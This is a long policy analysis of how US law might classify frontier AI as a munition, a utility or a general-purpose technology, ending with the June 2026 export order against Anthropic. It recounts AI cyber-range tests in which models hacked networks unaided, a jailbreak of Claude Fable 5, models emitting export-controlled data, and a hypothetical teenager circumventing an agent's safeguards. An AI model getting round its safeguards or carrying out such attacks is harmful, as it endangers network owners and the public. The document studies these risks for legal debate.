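# Legal Consequences of Classifying AI as a Weapon, a Utility or a General-Purpose Technology

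## What it means to put a technology in a legal category

Artificial intelligence (AI) has no settled place in American law. Congress and the states long ago wrote separate rules for weapons, public utilities and ordinary commercial goods. The rules that apply to a technology determine which officials may control it, what its makers must do, and who may see or use it. Arguments over how tightly to govern AI therefore often begin with whether it is a weapon, a utility like electric power, or a general-purpose technology that ordinary law can handle. Most of the law at stake is in the United States, where the leading Western AI laboratories are based. The European Union has created its own legal category for AI.

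The dispute is mainly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A language model learns by predicting words that the training process hides from it. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that what the model learns this way lets it do many tasks for which nobody trained it. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are usually billions of numbers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers, while a customer with remote access can only send requests over a network and receive answers. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, written as a power of ten, so 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros.

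### From definition to duty

A statute or agency regulation defines a class of things. An official or a court then finds that a particular thing belongs to the class, or its maker works this out from the definition. Legal powers and duties then apply, whether or not the maker thinks the label fits.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, is a small example of these steps. The order defined a class called "dual-use foundation models". According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (2024), the class covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. The order's examples included helping non-experts make biological weapons and escaping human control by deception. A model could belong to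 the class even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses. A company would struggle to apply that test to its own product, so the order also set an interim test of more than 10^26 operations of training compute. Developers of covered models had to report to the government until President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025.

A category can also have very few legal consequences. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, created a class of "covered frontier models". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as expanding voluntary national security oversight without requiring developers to get a license or clear a model with the government in advance. A developer learns little from knowing that a model is in the class until it reads what the order attaches to membership.

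### Categories, analogies and names

Much talk of AI as a weapon or a utility is analogy. Comparing a frontier model to a nuclear bomb or the electricity grid may persuade a legislature to act, but the comparison alone gives officials no power. Many official descriptions of AI also confer no power by themselves. The July 2025 order on AI exports, which George Mason University's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320* (2025) reproduces, calls AI "a foundational technology" and refers to "general-purpose and frontier AI capabilities", but these phrases are part of a statement of purpose and do not move any model into or out of a regulated class.

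An official name is different from a legal category, and the United States adopted a new official name for AI in 2026. On September 29, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The wording followed a poll on the president's Truth Social account. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that 65% of more than 50,000 votes preferred "super intelligence" to "superior intelligence".

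The order covers correspondence, websites, reports, policy papers and other non-statutory documents. The law firm Wiley (2026) pointed out in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. The order defines SI using the United States Code's existing definition of AI, at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), which covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. An earlier Trump order, printed in the Federal Register (2025), used the same definition for AI. The renaming therefore did not change which systems federal law covers.

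The renaming made the vocabulary odder because "superintelligence" was already a term of art, as Croxton notes in *'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Researchers generally use it for a system that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work, but the borrowed definition is broad enough to include a spam filter. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes voluntary AI standards, had retitled its AI topic page by the day after the signing, but the page, *Super intelligence* (2017), still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework". Dickey, in *AI by any other name?* (2026), expects organisations to have to manage two vocabularies that refer to the same systems in some settings but perhaps not in all. That is a nuisance for compliance departments, and it could cause disputes if a future contract or rule uses "SI" without defining it.

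One part of the order could lead to a change of legal category. It gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until November 28, 2026, to submit proposed legislative language for a federal definition of SI, including possible changes to the statutory definition of AI. No draft had appeared in news coverage by early December, though Kratsios may have submitted one without publishing it. A draft would have no legal force until Congress enacted it. If Congress did, Wiley expects the changes to affect statutes that rely on the present definition, including the CHIPS and Science Act and the laws that authorise NIST's work on AI standards. A narrower definition could then remove simpler systems from the scope of those statutes, which a change of name alone cannot do.

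### The three categories

Legally, treating frontier AI as a weapon would most directly mean treating it as a munition, or "defense article". Munitions are the items on the United States Munitions List, and the State Department controls them under the arms-export regulations (ITAR). Sending one abroad generally requires a licence, and showing its technical data to a foreign colleague in California can require one too, because the law also treats that disclosure as an export. The rules restrict who can obtain a munition, so even a badly designed one may be lawfully exported.

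A public utility, such as an electricity or water company, is a business that must serve everyone on fair terms, usually at prices a regulator approves. Common carriers, which transport goods or messages, must likewise serve everyone without unreasonable discrimination. These laws regulate a company and its service, mainly to protect customers from being turned away or overcharged. The duty to serve conflicts with weapons law, which requires arms exporters to refuse certain customers.

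"General-purpose technology" is an economists' term for a technology, such as electricity, that spreads across the economy, keeps improving and prompts further invention. The label carries no licensing requirement or duty to serve. In the legal debate, people use it to argue for leaving AI under the ordinary law of each field where it is used, so that medical regulators deal with medical AI and employment law covers hiring software. The term is easy to confuse with the EU AI Act's "general-purpose AI model", which is a legal category and imposes duties on the model's provider. The Act defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products.

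These categories overlap. Many goods with both civil and military uses are "dual-use items", which the Commerce Department controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). They are controlled without being classed simply as weapons, and the same item may need a licence for export to one country but not to another. Electricity is both a regulated utility and economists' standard example of a general-purpose technology. The same label can also have different legal consequences. Biden's executive order applied the export-law term "dual-use" to some foundation models, but its reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on industrial mobilisation, and required no export licence.

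### Who classifies, and what they classify

Congress can create a category entirely by statute, but more often it writes a broad definition and leaves an agency to fill in the details. A statute is slow to pass and amend, but it has more democratic legitimacy than a regulation and withstands legal challenges that could overturn one. Agencies can move faster and usually know more about the subject. The Institute for Law & AI regards combining a broad statute with agency rules as a way to get some of the benefits of both.

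Courts decide whether an agency has stayed within its statute, and American courts have lately become stricter. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Under the major questions doctrine, judges also require clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides something of great economic or political importance. An agency that tried to stretch an old statute over the whole frontier AI industry would face both obstacles. Treaty bodies also classify technologies, as when the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added the Novichok nerve agents to the treaty's strictest schedule in 2019. Such a decision binds private firms only once domestic law gives it effect.

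None of these bodies has to classify "AI" as a whole. Suppose a chemist in Toronto uses a web browser to ask an American model a question. The model's weights and the chips that run it stay in a data centre in Texas. The chemist has remote access, and only the output, a page of text, leaves the country. Rules that covered only chip exports or the transfer of weights would not apply to this exchange. A rule on remote access would apply, and a rule on outputs might too if the page held controlled technical information about, say, a nerve agent. The government could instead classify the company, by making it a common carrier or by designating it a supply-chain risk, which bars a supplier from specified government contracts.

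People who call for "treating AI as a weapon" often don't say which of these layers they mean, though the choice makes a large practical difference. Controls on weights most affect developers who publish them for anyone to download, while controls on remote access affect the ordinary business of selling AI over the internet. An order can also apply to a single developer, as the export order to Anthropic did in June 2026. Classifications can change too, and the United States has moved encryption, satellites and broadband between categories.

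### Drawing the line around a frontier model

Any category narrower than "AI" needs a test for which models it covers. The Institute for Law & AI compares several attempts at such a test, including the one in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

| Measure | Name of the class | Test | Who could change the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, interim test (rescinded) | Dual-use foundation model | Training compute above 10^26, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Commerce Department |
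| California SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | Covered model | Training compute above 10^26 and a compute cost above $100 million; lower limits for fine-tuned versions of covered models | A state agency for the compute figures from 2027; only the legislature for the cost figures |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | "High impact capabilities", which the Act presumes above 10^25, or a decision by the European Commission | European Commission for the compute figure |

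The European compute threshold is one-tenth of the American ones, and it works differently. Under the Biden order's interim test, a general-purpose model was covered only if it crossed the threshold. In the EU, a model below the threshold can also be covered if its capabilities warrant it, and the Commission may consider factors such as benchmark results and the number of users.

The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* models that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. The second test was meant to cover equally capable models that better methods would produce with less compute. The final version replaced that test with the cost floor, so a model had to be both large *and* expensive to be covered. As computing got cheaper, a growing number of capable models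 would have fallen below the cost floor, though the Senate version would still have covered them.

Compute thresholds are popular because developers can estimate compute before training starts and regulators can check it afterwards. But compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. Wang and colleagues argue that general-purpose AI is a poor "regulatory target", their term for what a rule is designed to govern. One model may screen job applicants, write children's stories and draft contracts, and the dangers in those uses have little in common. The uses share technical features, such as the model's size, so rules aimed at the model are broad but shallow. Wang and colleagues also find statutory language that does not fit its target. A New Mexico bill, HB 60, requires disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output, which makes sense for a credit-scoring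 program but very little sense for a general-purpose model. They argue that the law should regulate uses and their effects instead of the model.

Their argument is persuasive for harms like biased hiring, where the employer's use of the system matters more than how the developer trained it. It is weaker when someone steals the model's weights, or when a model can find and exploit software flaws across many targets. In those cases the model itself is dangerous wherever it ends up, and a rule for each use comes too late. Much of the disagreement between the weapon view and the general-purpose view is about which kind of harm will matter most.

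The categories differ most in their effects on the autonomy of AI laboratories, safety duties, secrecy and international coordination. A category can affect whether the people who run a laboratory still choose what to build and whom to serve. Safety duties also vary, since a developer could satisfy every export rule with a model it had barely tested. Controls on technical data can prevent research from being published and keep foreign scientists out of the laboratory. A category that keeps a model from a rival country may also keep it from an ally that wants to test it.

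## The case for treating frontier AI as a weapon

People who want the law to treat frontier AI as a weapon start from what the newest models can do. A chatbot can explain how to cause harm, but a person still has to do it. An AI agent, a model that uses software tools and works through long tasks on its own, can carry out many of the steps itself. Noah Smith, an economics writer, argues in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* that agents are therefore becoming weapons. The public can buy them with almost no protection beyond the safeguards companies build in, and Smith asks why the law controls guns and tanks but not agents.

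Smith takes part of his reasoning from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, whom he quotes at length. Killing on a large scale takes both motive and ability, and the few people with the training to make a plague have rarely wanted to release one. Amodei fears that "a genius in everyone's pocket" could end that protection. In an example he admits is extreme, Smith imagines an angry teenager who gets around an AI agent's safeguards, has it design a lethal virus that spreads before anyone falls ill, and tells it to order a sample from a laboratory.

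Smith also draws on Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery. Thompson takes Amodei's comparison of AI to nuclear weapons literally. He argues that if a private company had built nuclear weapons and then tried to dictate terms to the American military, the government would have every incentive to destroy the company. Smith agrees that no state can give up its monopoly on force. This argument supports government power over the company itself, whereas the story of the teenager supports limits on who can use the model. Weapons law is much better suited to limiting who can obtain something than to giving the government power over the company that makes it.

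### What the hacking tests found

The best evidence for the weapon view comes from tests of whether models can break into computer networks. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges and lets models attack them. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step range that simulates a small, weakly defended network. Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

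By December the AI Security Institute had developed a much harder range, Zero Energy, in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The institute's technical paper, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes a company network with a reviewed security design and no intentionally planted way in. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts its quickest run at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

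The test conditions favoured the models. The institute turned off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A customer using the public version could not simply repeat the result. The lack of defenders weakens the weapon argument more than the lack of safeguards does, because many real targets have people watching, while a thief who stole the weights could remove the safeguards. The National Cyber Security Centre evidently took the result seriously. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported its advice that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

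Tests on real software and hardware also show large gains. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that success on its "Hard" challenges rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra, and on its "Easy" ones from 14% to 63%. Neither model solved a challenge in the top tier, "Elite". OpenAI classifies a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, for example, the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. Reaching it has consequences under OpenAI's own policy but not under arms-export law.

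The pace of improvement is part of the case, because statutes take years to pass. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that the AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, the institute had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Newer models have since beaten the revised projection too.

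Evidence on biological and chemical weapons is thinner. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) points out that the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a well-known benchmark, mostly measures what a model knows. A model that can answer questions about chemical precursors may still be unable to design a workable synthesis. The paper also cites research in which AI built for drug discovery generated thousands of potentially lethal compounds, but most definitions of a frontier model would exclude such a specialised tool. An essay in Lawfare lists biology first among the areas where a sudden jump like Mythos could come next, but this is a forecast.

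Anthropic chose not to release Mythos Preview broadly. It let only a few operators of critical infrastructure use the model, and set aside $100 million to help them repair their systems. An article in Just Security welcomed the decision but argued that it did not amount to security. The next company to build such a model might sell it to everyone, so advocates of classifying frontier AI as a weapon want a rule that does not depend on the company's judgement.

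### Getting a model onto the Munitions List

The most developed rule of this kind is the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. Section 38 lets the president decide what counts as a "defense article" and control its export. The State Department uses that power through the ITAR, which contain the Munitions List. The current version, *The United States Munitions List* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), has 21 categories. The first 20 run from firearms to submarines, and the last is a catch-all. Many entries define items by function or measured performance. For example, one covers radar that can produce images with a resolution finer than 0.3 metres. No entry covers general-purpose AI models as such.

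The State Department could add AI models to the U.S. Munitions List. According to the regulation that CustomsMobile reprints, State makes designations with the Defense Department's agreement, and the list changes only by amendment under section 38 of the Arms Export Control Act. The State Department (2025) describes its standard for most items as whether they "provide a critical military or intelligence advantage". Officials revise the list fairly often. A rule published in August 2025 removed some items, added others and took effect within three weeks. State treats these revisions as a foreign-affairs function, which exempts them from the usual requirement for public notice and comment. Adding a model would be easier than removing it, because Congress must receive 30 days' notice before State takes an item off the list, and the Act has no matching requirement for additions.

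A faster route is Category XXI, which can hold any article that the rest of the list omits until State amends the proper category. The director of the Office of Defense Trade Controls Policy alone decides what goes there.

Companies normally classify their own products, using the process for working through the list in eCFR's *General Policies and Processes*. A developer in doubt can ask the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, the State Department office that runs the system, for a "commodity jurisdiction" ruling. eCFR's *Commodity jurisdiction determination requests* explains that the company files Form DS-4076 and the directorate, after consulting other agencies, determines whether the list covers the product. If it does not, the product usually falls under the Commerce Department's dual-use controls. A laboratory might request a ruling to get written confirmation that its model is not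 on the list, but the directorate could rule that it is.

### What a listed model's developer would have to do

If the State Department listed a model, its developer would first have to register with the directorate as an arms manufacturer and pay an annual fee. This duty applies to anyone in the business of making defense articles, including firms that never export.

A listed article also needs a licence or an exemption to leave the country, as Stony Brook University tells its researchers. A licence application identifies the recipient and the intended use, and the recipient needs the State Department's permission to pass the article on. A laboratory would need approval to store the weights in a Norwegian data centre, and would generally need separate approval to use a different company's data centre in Japan.

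Disclosures to foreign colleagues can need licences too, even within the laboratory's own offices. JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* gives ordinary examples such as access to a code repository, a debugging session or a video call about system design. Green-card holders count as US persons, but engineers on work visas do not. The ITAR treat a disclosure to one of these engineers as an export to every country where the engineer has held citizenship or holds permanent residency. A disclosure to a Canadian engineer who once held Chinese citizenship is therefore also an export to China.

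The State Department does not normally license arms exports to countries including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The laboratory would be very unlikely to get a licence for that engineer, so it would have to keep the engineer away from the controlled parts of the model.

A model's answers can raise the same problem even if the model is not a munition. The ITAR control information needed to design, produce or operate a listed weapon, regardless of who or what wrote it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests by the Law Reform Institute on public models from four leading American developers. The testers asked straightforward questions and did not try to bypass safeguards. Every model produced information that the ITAR would probably control in at least one category of munition. The institute worked with an expert who had done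 such classifications for the State Department. Nobody built anything to check that the answers were accurate.

According to the article, the company offering the model is the exporter in such a case. Civil liability is strict, so a company could be liable even if it showed that a user had fooled its model. An exemption for public information would protect many answers, but perhaps not one that a model had newly pieced together for a single user. If this reading is right, some AI companies are already exporting technical data without licences, and listing the models would add to that problem.

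A wilful violation of the Act can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Civil penalties require no proof of wilfulness and can exceed $1.2 million per violation. The State Department can also bar violators from the arms trade.

A developer that thought State had made a mistake would have trouble getting a court to overturn it. Section 38(h) bars judicial review of the government's decision to designate an item as a defense article in its regulations. A private ruling about one product may be easier to challenge, because the section refers to designations in regulations. Developers could also bring constitutional claims, as programmers did when encryption software was on the list. Even so, the bar on review makes munitions law unusually attractive to an administration that wants to control AI quickly, because under most other statutes an agency would have to persuade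 a judge that Congress had given it power over the industry.

But the Act regulates exports and the arms trade, and Smith's teenager may well be an American buying from an American company. The gun controls Smith has in mind are part of domestic firearms law, which does not cover software. The Munitions List would not directly limit a sale to the teenager. It might do so indirectly, because a company that cannot tell which customers are foreign may have to cut off all of them. Anthropic did this with two models in June 2026 after a Commerce Department order (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

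### Software that the list already covers

The list already covers some military software, including command-and-control systems specially designed to operate other listed weapons, software specially designed to exploit radio signals for intelligence, and military or intelligence software for making or breaking codes. It also covers electronic systems under development with Defense Department funding, unless the contract says they are for both civil and military use. Category XVII covers every classified article not listed elsewhere, so if the government lawfully classified a model's weights, they would become a munition without a new entry for AI.

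These entries mostly don't cover a general-purpose model because of how its developer made it. Under a note in the category for targeting and imaging equipment, a product is not "specially designed for a military end user" if the maker developed it knowing that civilians would use it too. Records from the time of development must show that the maker knew this. A chatbot that an army happens to buy would easily meet this test. A version that a contractor had retrained to pick targets for a missile battery would be much harder to defend as civilian. Training data taken from listed weapons can also be controlled separately.

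The maker's purpose during development therefore matters, but the buyer's plans matter much less. FindLaw's *Policy on designating or determining defense articles and services* includes an official note that intended use after export does not, by itself, decide whether the ITAR apply. A military night-vision device is still a munition when a birdwatcher buys it. Under the same regulation, in eCFR's *Policy on designating or determining defense articles and services*, an article can qualify if it performs equivalently to something on the munitions list. An official who wanted to list a civilian AI model with military-grade abilities would probably start with that provision.

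### What "weapon" means in the law of war

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires a state that is studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but the Defense Department reviews the legality of its weapons as a matter of policy.

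The treaty does not define "weapon". Gupta and Reddie explain that reviewers consider effects, foreseeable use and the operational setting, so computer code can qualify. They conclude that an AI system for recognising targets is a means of warfare whether it runs in a missile or in a data centre. The reviewing state then assesses, among other things, whether soldiers could use the system and still distinguish fighters from civilians.

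What counts as a weapon under the law of war only partly overlaps with the Munitions List. Body armour can be on the list without being a weapon, and a commercial model that an army adopts for targeting may need an Article 36 review without being on the list. Article 36 binds states and does not limit what a company can sell or to whom. A government could therefore accept that a frontier model is a weapon under the law of war, and support the current talks on autonomous weapons, without restricting subscriptions to the model.

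### Compute, capability and intent

Gupta and Reddie use this body of law to criticize American AI policy. The "LLM Mirage" of their title is the belief that a model's danger depends mainly on the computing power behind it. They note that Ukraine's military uses small models with millions of parameters on computers about 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200 chip. There is also a dataset of Chinese origin for training a detector to find the radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. A rule with a threshold of 10^26 operations would cover neither the Ukrainian models nor such a detector, although both are closer to battlefield weapons than any chatbot is.

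They also argue that compute rules are politically fragile because officials never defined the "weaponization" they wanted to prevent. Within four months of the publication of the Biden administration's main rule on chip and model exports, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, citing burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy. In December 2025 the government approved sales of H200-class chips to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Neither decision required evidence that the danger had fallen, because no rule specified how to measure it.

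All this is a good reason not to define a weapon by compute, but a much weaker reason not to list a model, because the Munitions List already sorts many items by what they can do. Gupta and Reddie's own definition supports the weapon case. It covers intentional harmful use and any system with the "objective immediate capability" to cause harm or materially help someone cause it. They write that a system able to generate exploits for unknown software flaws meets this test whatever its developer intended, while a crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to find military targets does not.

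Their January 2026 paper held that the most important AI applications in a great-power conflict were specialised systems, not frontier language models. That may still be true of drones and missiles, but results since April have made it hard to maintain for hacking. Their definition is also too broad. It covers tools that give one side an "asymmetric advantage in conflict", including some for planning logistics, and a State Department official would struggle to say which scheduling software it excludes.

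### The nuclear comparison

Much of the rhetoric for the weapon view draws on nuclear history. In 2024 a congressional advisory commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and in 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that such analogies are misdirecting policy, but she finds one of them useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of a few AI companies similarly make decisions alone about models that could eventually harm millions. In both cases, she writes, the public and national leaders have worried about one person holding so much power.

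The comparison with nuclear weapons fails on release. A nuclear launch kills directly, while a released model does harm later, when some of its many users use it maliciously. Gibbons quotes two experts who found no nuclear counterpart to releasing such a capability to the public. This weakens Thompson's argument in particular, because nuclear weapons have no civilian customers, whereas seizing a frontier model from a private firm could cut off hospitals and software companies that use it every day.

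The analogy can also confuse people about which law they are asking for. The United States governs nuclear weapons and materials chiefly through the Atomic Energy Act, which is much stricter and more secretive than the ITAR. The ITAR's Munitions List mainly covers items such as rifles, radar and armour, which private companies make and sell for profit under licence. Someone who thinks nuclear weapons are a poor model for AI could still think radar is a decent one.

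### A general tool with a weapon's abilities

Supporters of the weapon category can concede most of this and still argue that a product's harmless uses do not cancel a dangerous one. The AI Security Institute thinks hacking ability increasingly comes as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A developer could therefore set out to build a better programming assistant and end up with one that can break into company networks. When the government acted against Anthropic in June, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a way round one model's safeguards had enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that the flaws this exposed were minor and that other public models could also find them.

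Smith himself raises a counterexample. A driver can kill a crowd with a car, yet people may own cars because the economy depends on them. Saxe's *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* makes a similar case with Metasploit, a toolkit of ready-made attacks that companies use to test their own networks. Metasploit also caused alarm, but Saxe argues that such tools have always helped defenders more than attackers. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that tight controls could concentrate power in a few companies and agencies while leaving the vulnerable systems unfixed. Saxe's history is encouraging, but Metasploit needed a skilled person to run it, unlike the Astra models, which needed no human operator.

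The by-product finding also makes the weapon category hard to apply narrowly. The State Department could list as munitions any models that can break into a hardened network unaided with their safeguards off. On the December results, that would cover GPT-6.2 Astra but not GPT-5.6 Sol. But if hacking skill grows along with programming skill, the listing would cover the best programming models on the market, and probably the average ones within a year or so.

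## Export controls on AI models and the June 2026 order to Anthropic

The American government first restricted who could use a frontier model in June 2026, when the Commerce Department applied the export rules for dual-use items rather than the Munitions List. Those rules let officials act against one company within hours, without classifying its product as a weapon. It is much less clear whether they also let officials decide who may query a model, and no court has ruled on this.

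### How dual-use control works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use an item.

Many controls work through a public list. BIS gives an item an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and the number and the destination determine whether the seller needs a licence. A list entry applies to every company that makes the item.

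Other controls depend on who the customer is and how they will use the item. The end-use and end-user rules in Part 744 of the EAR can require a licence even for an item that is not on the control list. A company that may freely ship a pump to a dairy could need a licence to ship the same pump to a buyer that runs a chemical weapons plant.

Under the EAR's deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export. The rule is less strict than its ITAR counterpart because it depends only on the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, a Canadian engineer who once held Chinese citizenship counts as Canadian under the EAR.

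BIS can apply an end-use rule to a single company by sending it an is-informed letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about specific customers in China. A public rule often follows. BIS can act quickly by letter because it doesn't have to propose a rule and wait for comments, but other companies can't see what standard it applied.

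### The list entry for model weights

On January 13, 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule mainly concerned the worldwide licensing of advanced chips, but it also added model weights to the control list by creating ECCN 4E091 for what BIS called "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". Developers of closed-weight models keep the weights private, so the entry did not cover published weights.

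Trade Compliance Resource Hub (2025) advised that the rule could also make cloud companies liable, in some cases, for aiding a violation if a customer exported a model without a licence. It therefore recommended that these companies ask customers about any plans to export a model.

Exporters had until May 15, 2025, to comply. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff to ignore it, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS did not amend the regulations until 18 months later, in a rule on chips that took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the new rule removed most of the old one, including ECCN 4E091.

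In June 2026 the regulations still contained an entry for model weights that BIS had promised not to enforce. Commerce did not rely on that entry against Anthropic. Doing so would have meant reviving, for one company, a rule the administration had publicly blamed for stifling innovation. The entry would also have been little use for restricting customers, because they never receive the weights.

### From release to recall and back

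Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for use in defending computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the jailbreak on June 11 during a White House call about something else. Officials sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other companies.

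The two sides describe the next day differently. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw its latest model. A source on Anthropic's side says the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without explaining it.

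The letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model, or giving any foreign national access to it anywhere in the world. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. News Times (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's copy of the letter, noted that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

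American citizens could still lawfully use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check anyone's nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both off for all customers. Its other models stayed online. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. Within days, more than a hundred technology and security executives asked Lutnick to lift the ban. In a letter quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, they argued that the ban had taken the best models away from defenders.

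Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. Lutnick eased the order on June 26 in a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. Fable 5 remained restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time".

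The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This makes sense if the government was mainly concerned about who the users were, because officials could check a short list of organisations but not the public.

Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reported that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promises to let government partners test major new models and their safeguards before release, to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, and to set aside computing power for government research. Some of these commitments extend work Anthropic was already doing with the government, but Commerce still used an export law to pressure a company over how it tests and releases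 its products at home.

### What the jailbreak showed

David Sacks gave the government's version on X that weekend. According to Fortune's (2026) summary, he said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak and that the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. In Sacks's account, Amodei refused, and officials then reluctantly imposed the export control.

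Other accounts suggest the jailbreak was only part of the reason. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a fear of distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security apparatus, perhaps within weeks. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The Post also reported that Anthropic had damaged officials' trust by adding about 50 organisations to the 111 they had approved to use Mythos.

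A company can patch a jailbreak but can do very little about the state of the government's networks. Distillation is a risk for any developer that sells access to a model. The jailbreak probably explains the order's June 12 date better than its breadth.

Anthropic describes the jailbreak as trivial. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same night, the company says the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. People already knew about the few vulnerabilities that Fable 5 found this way.

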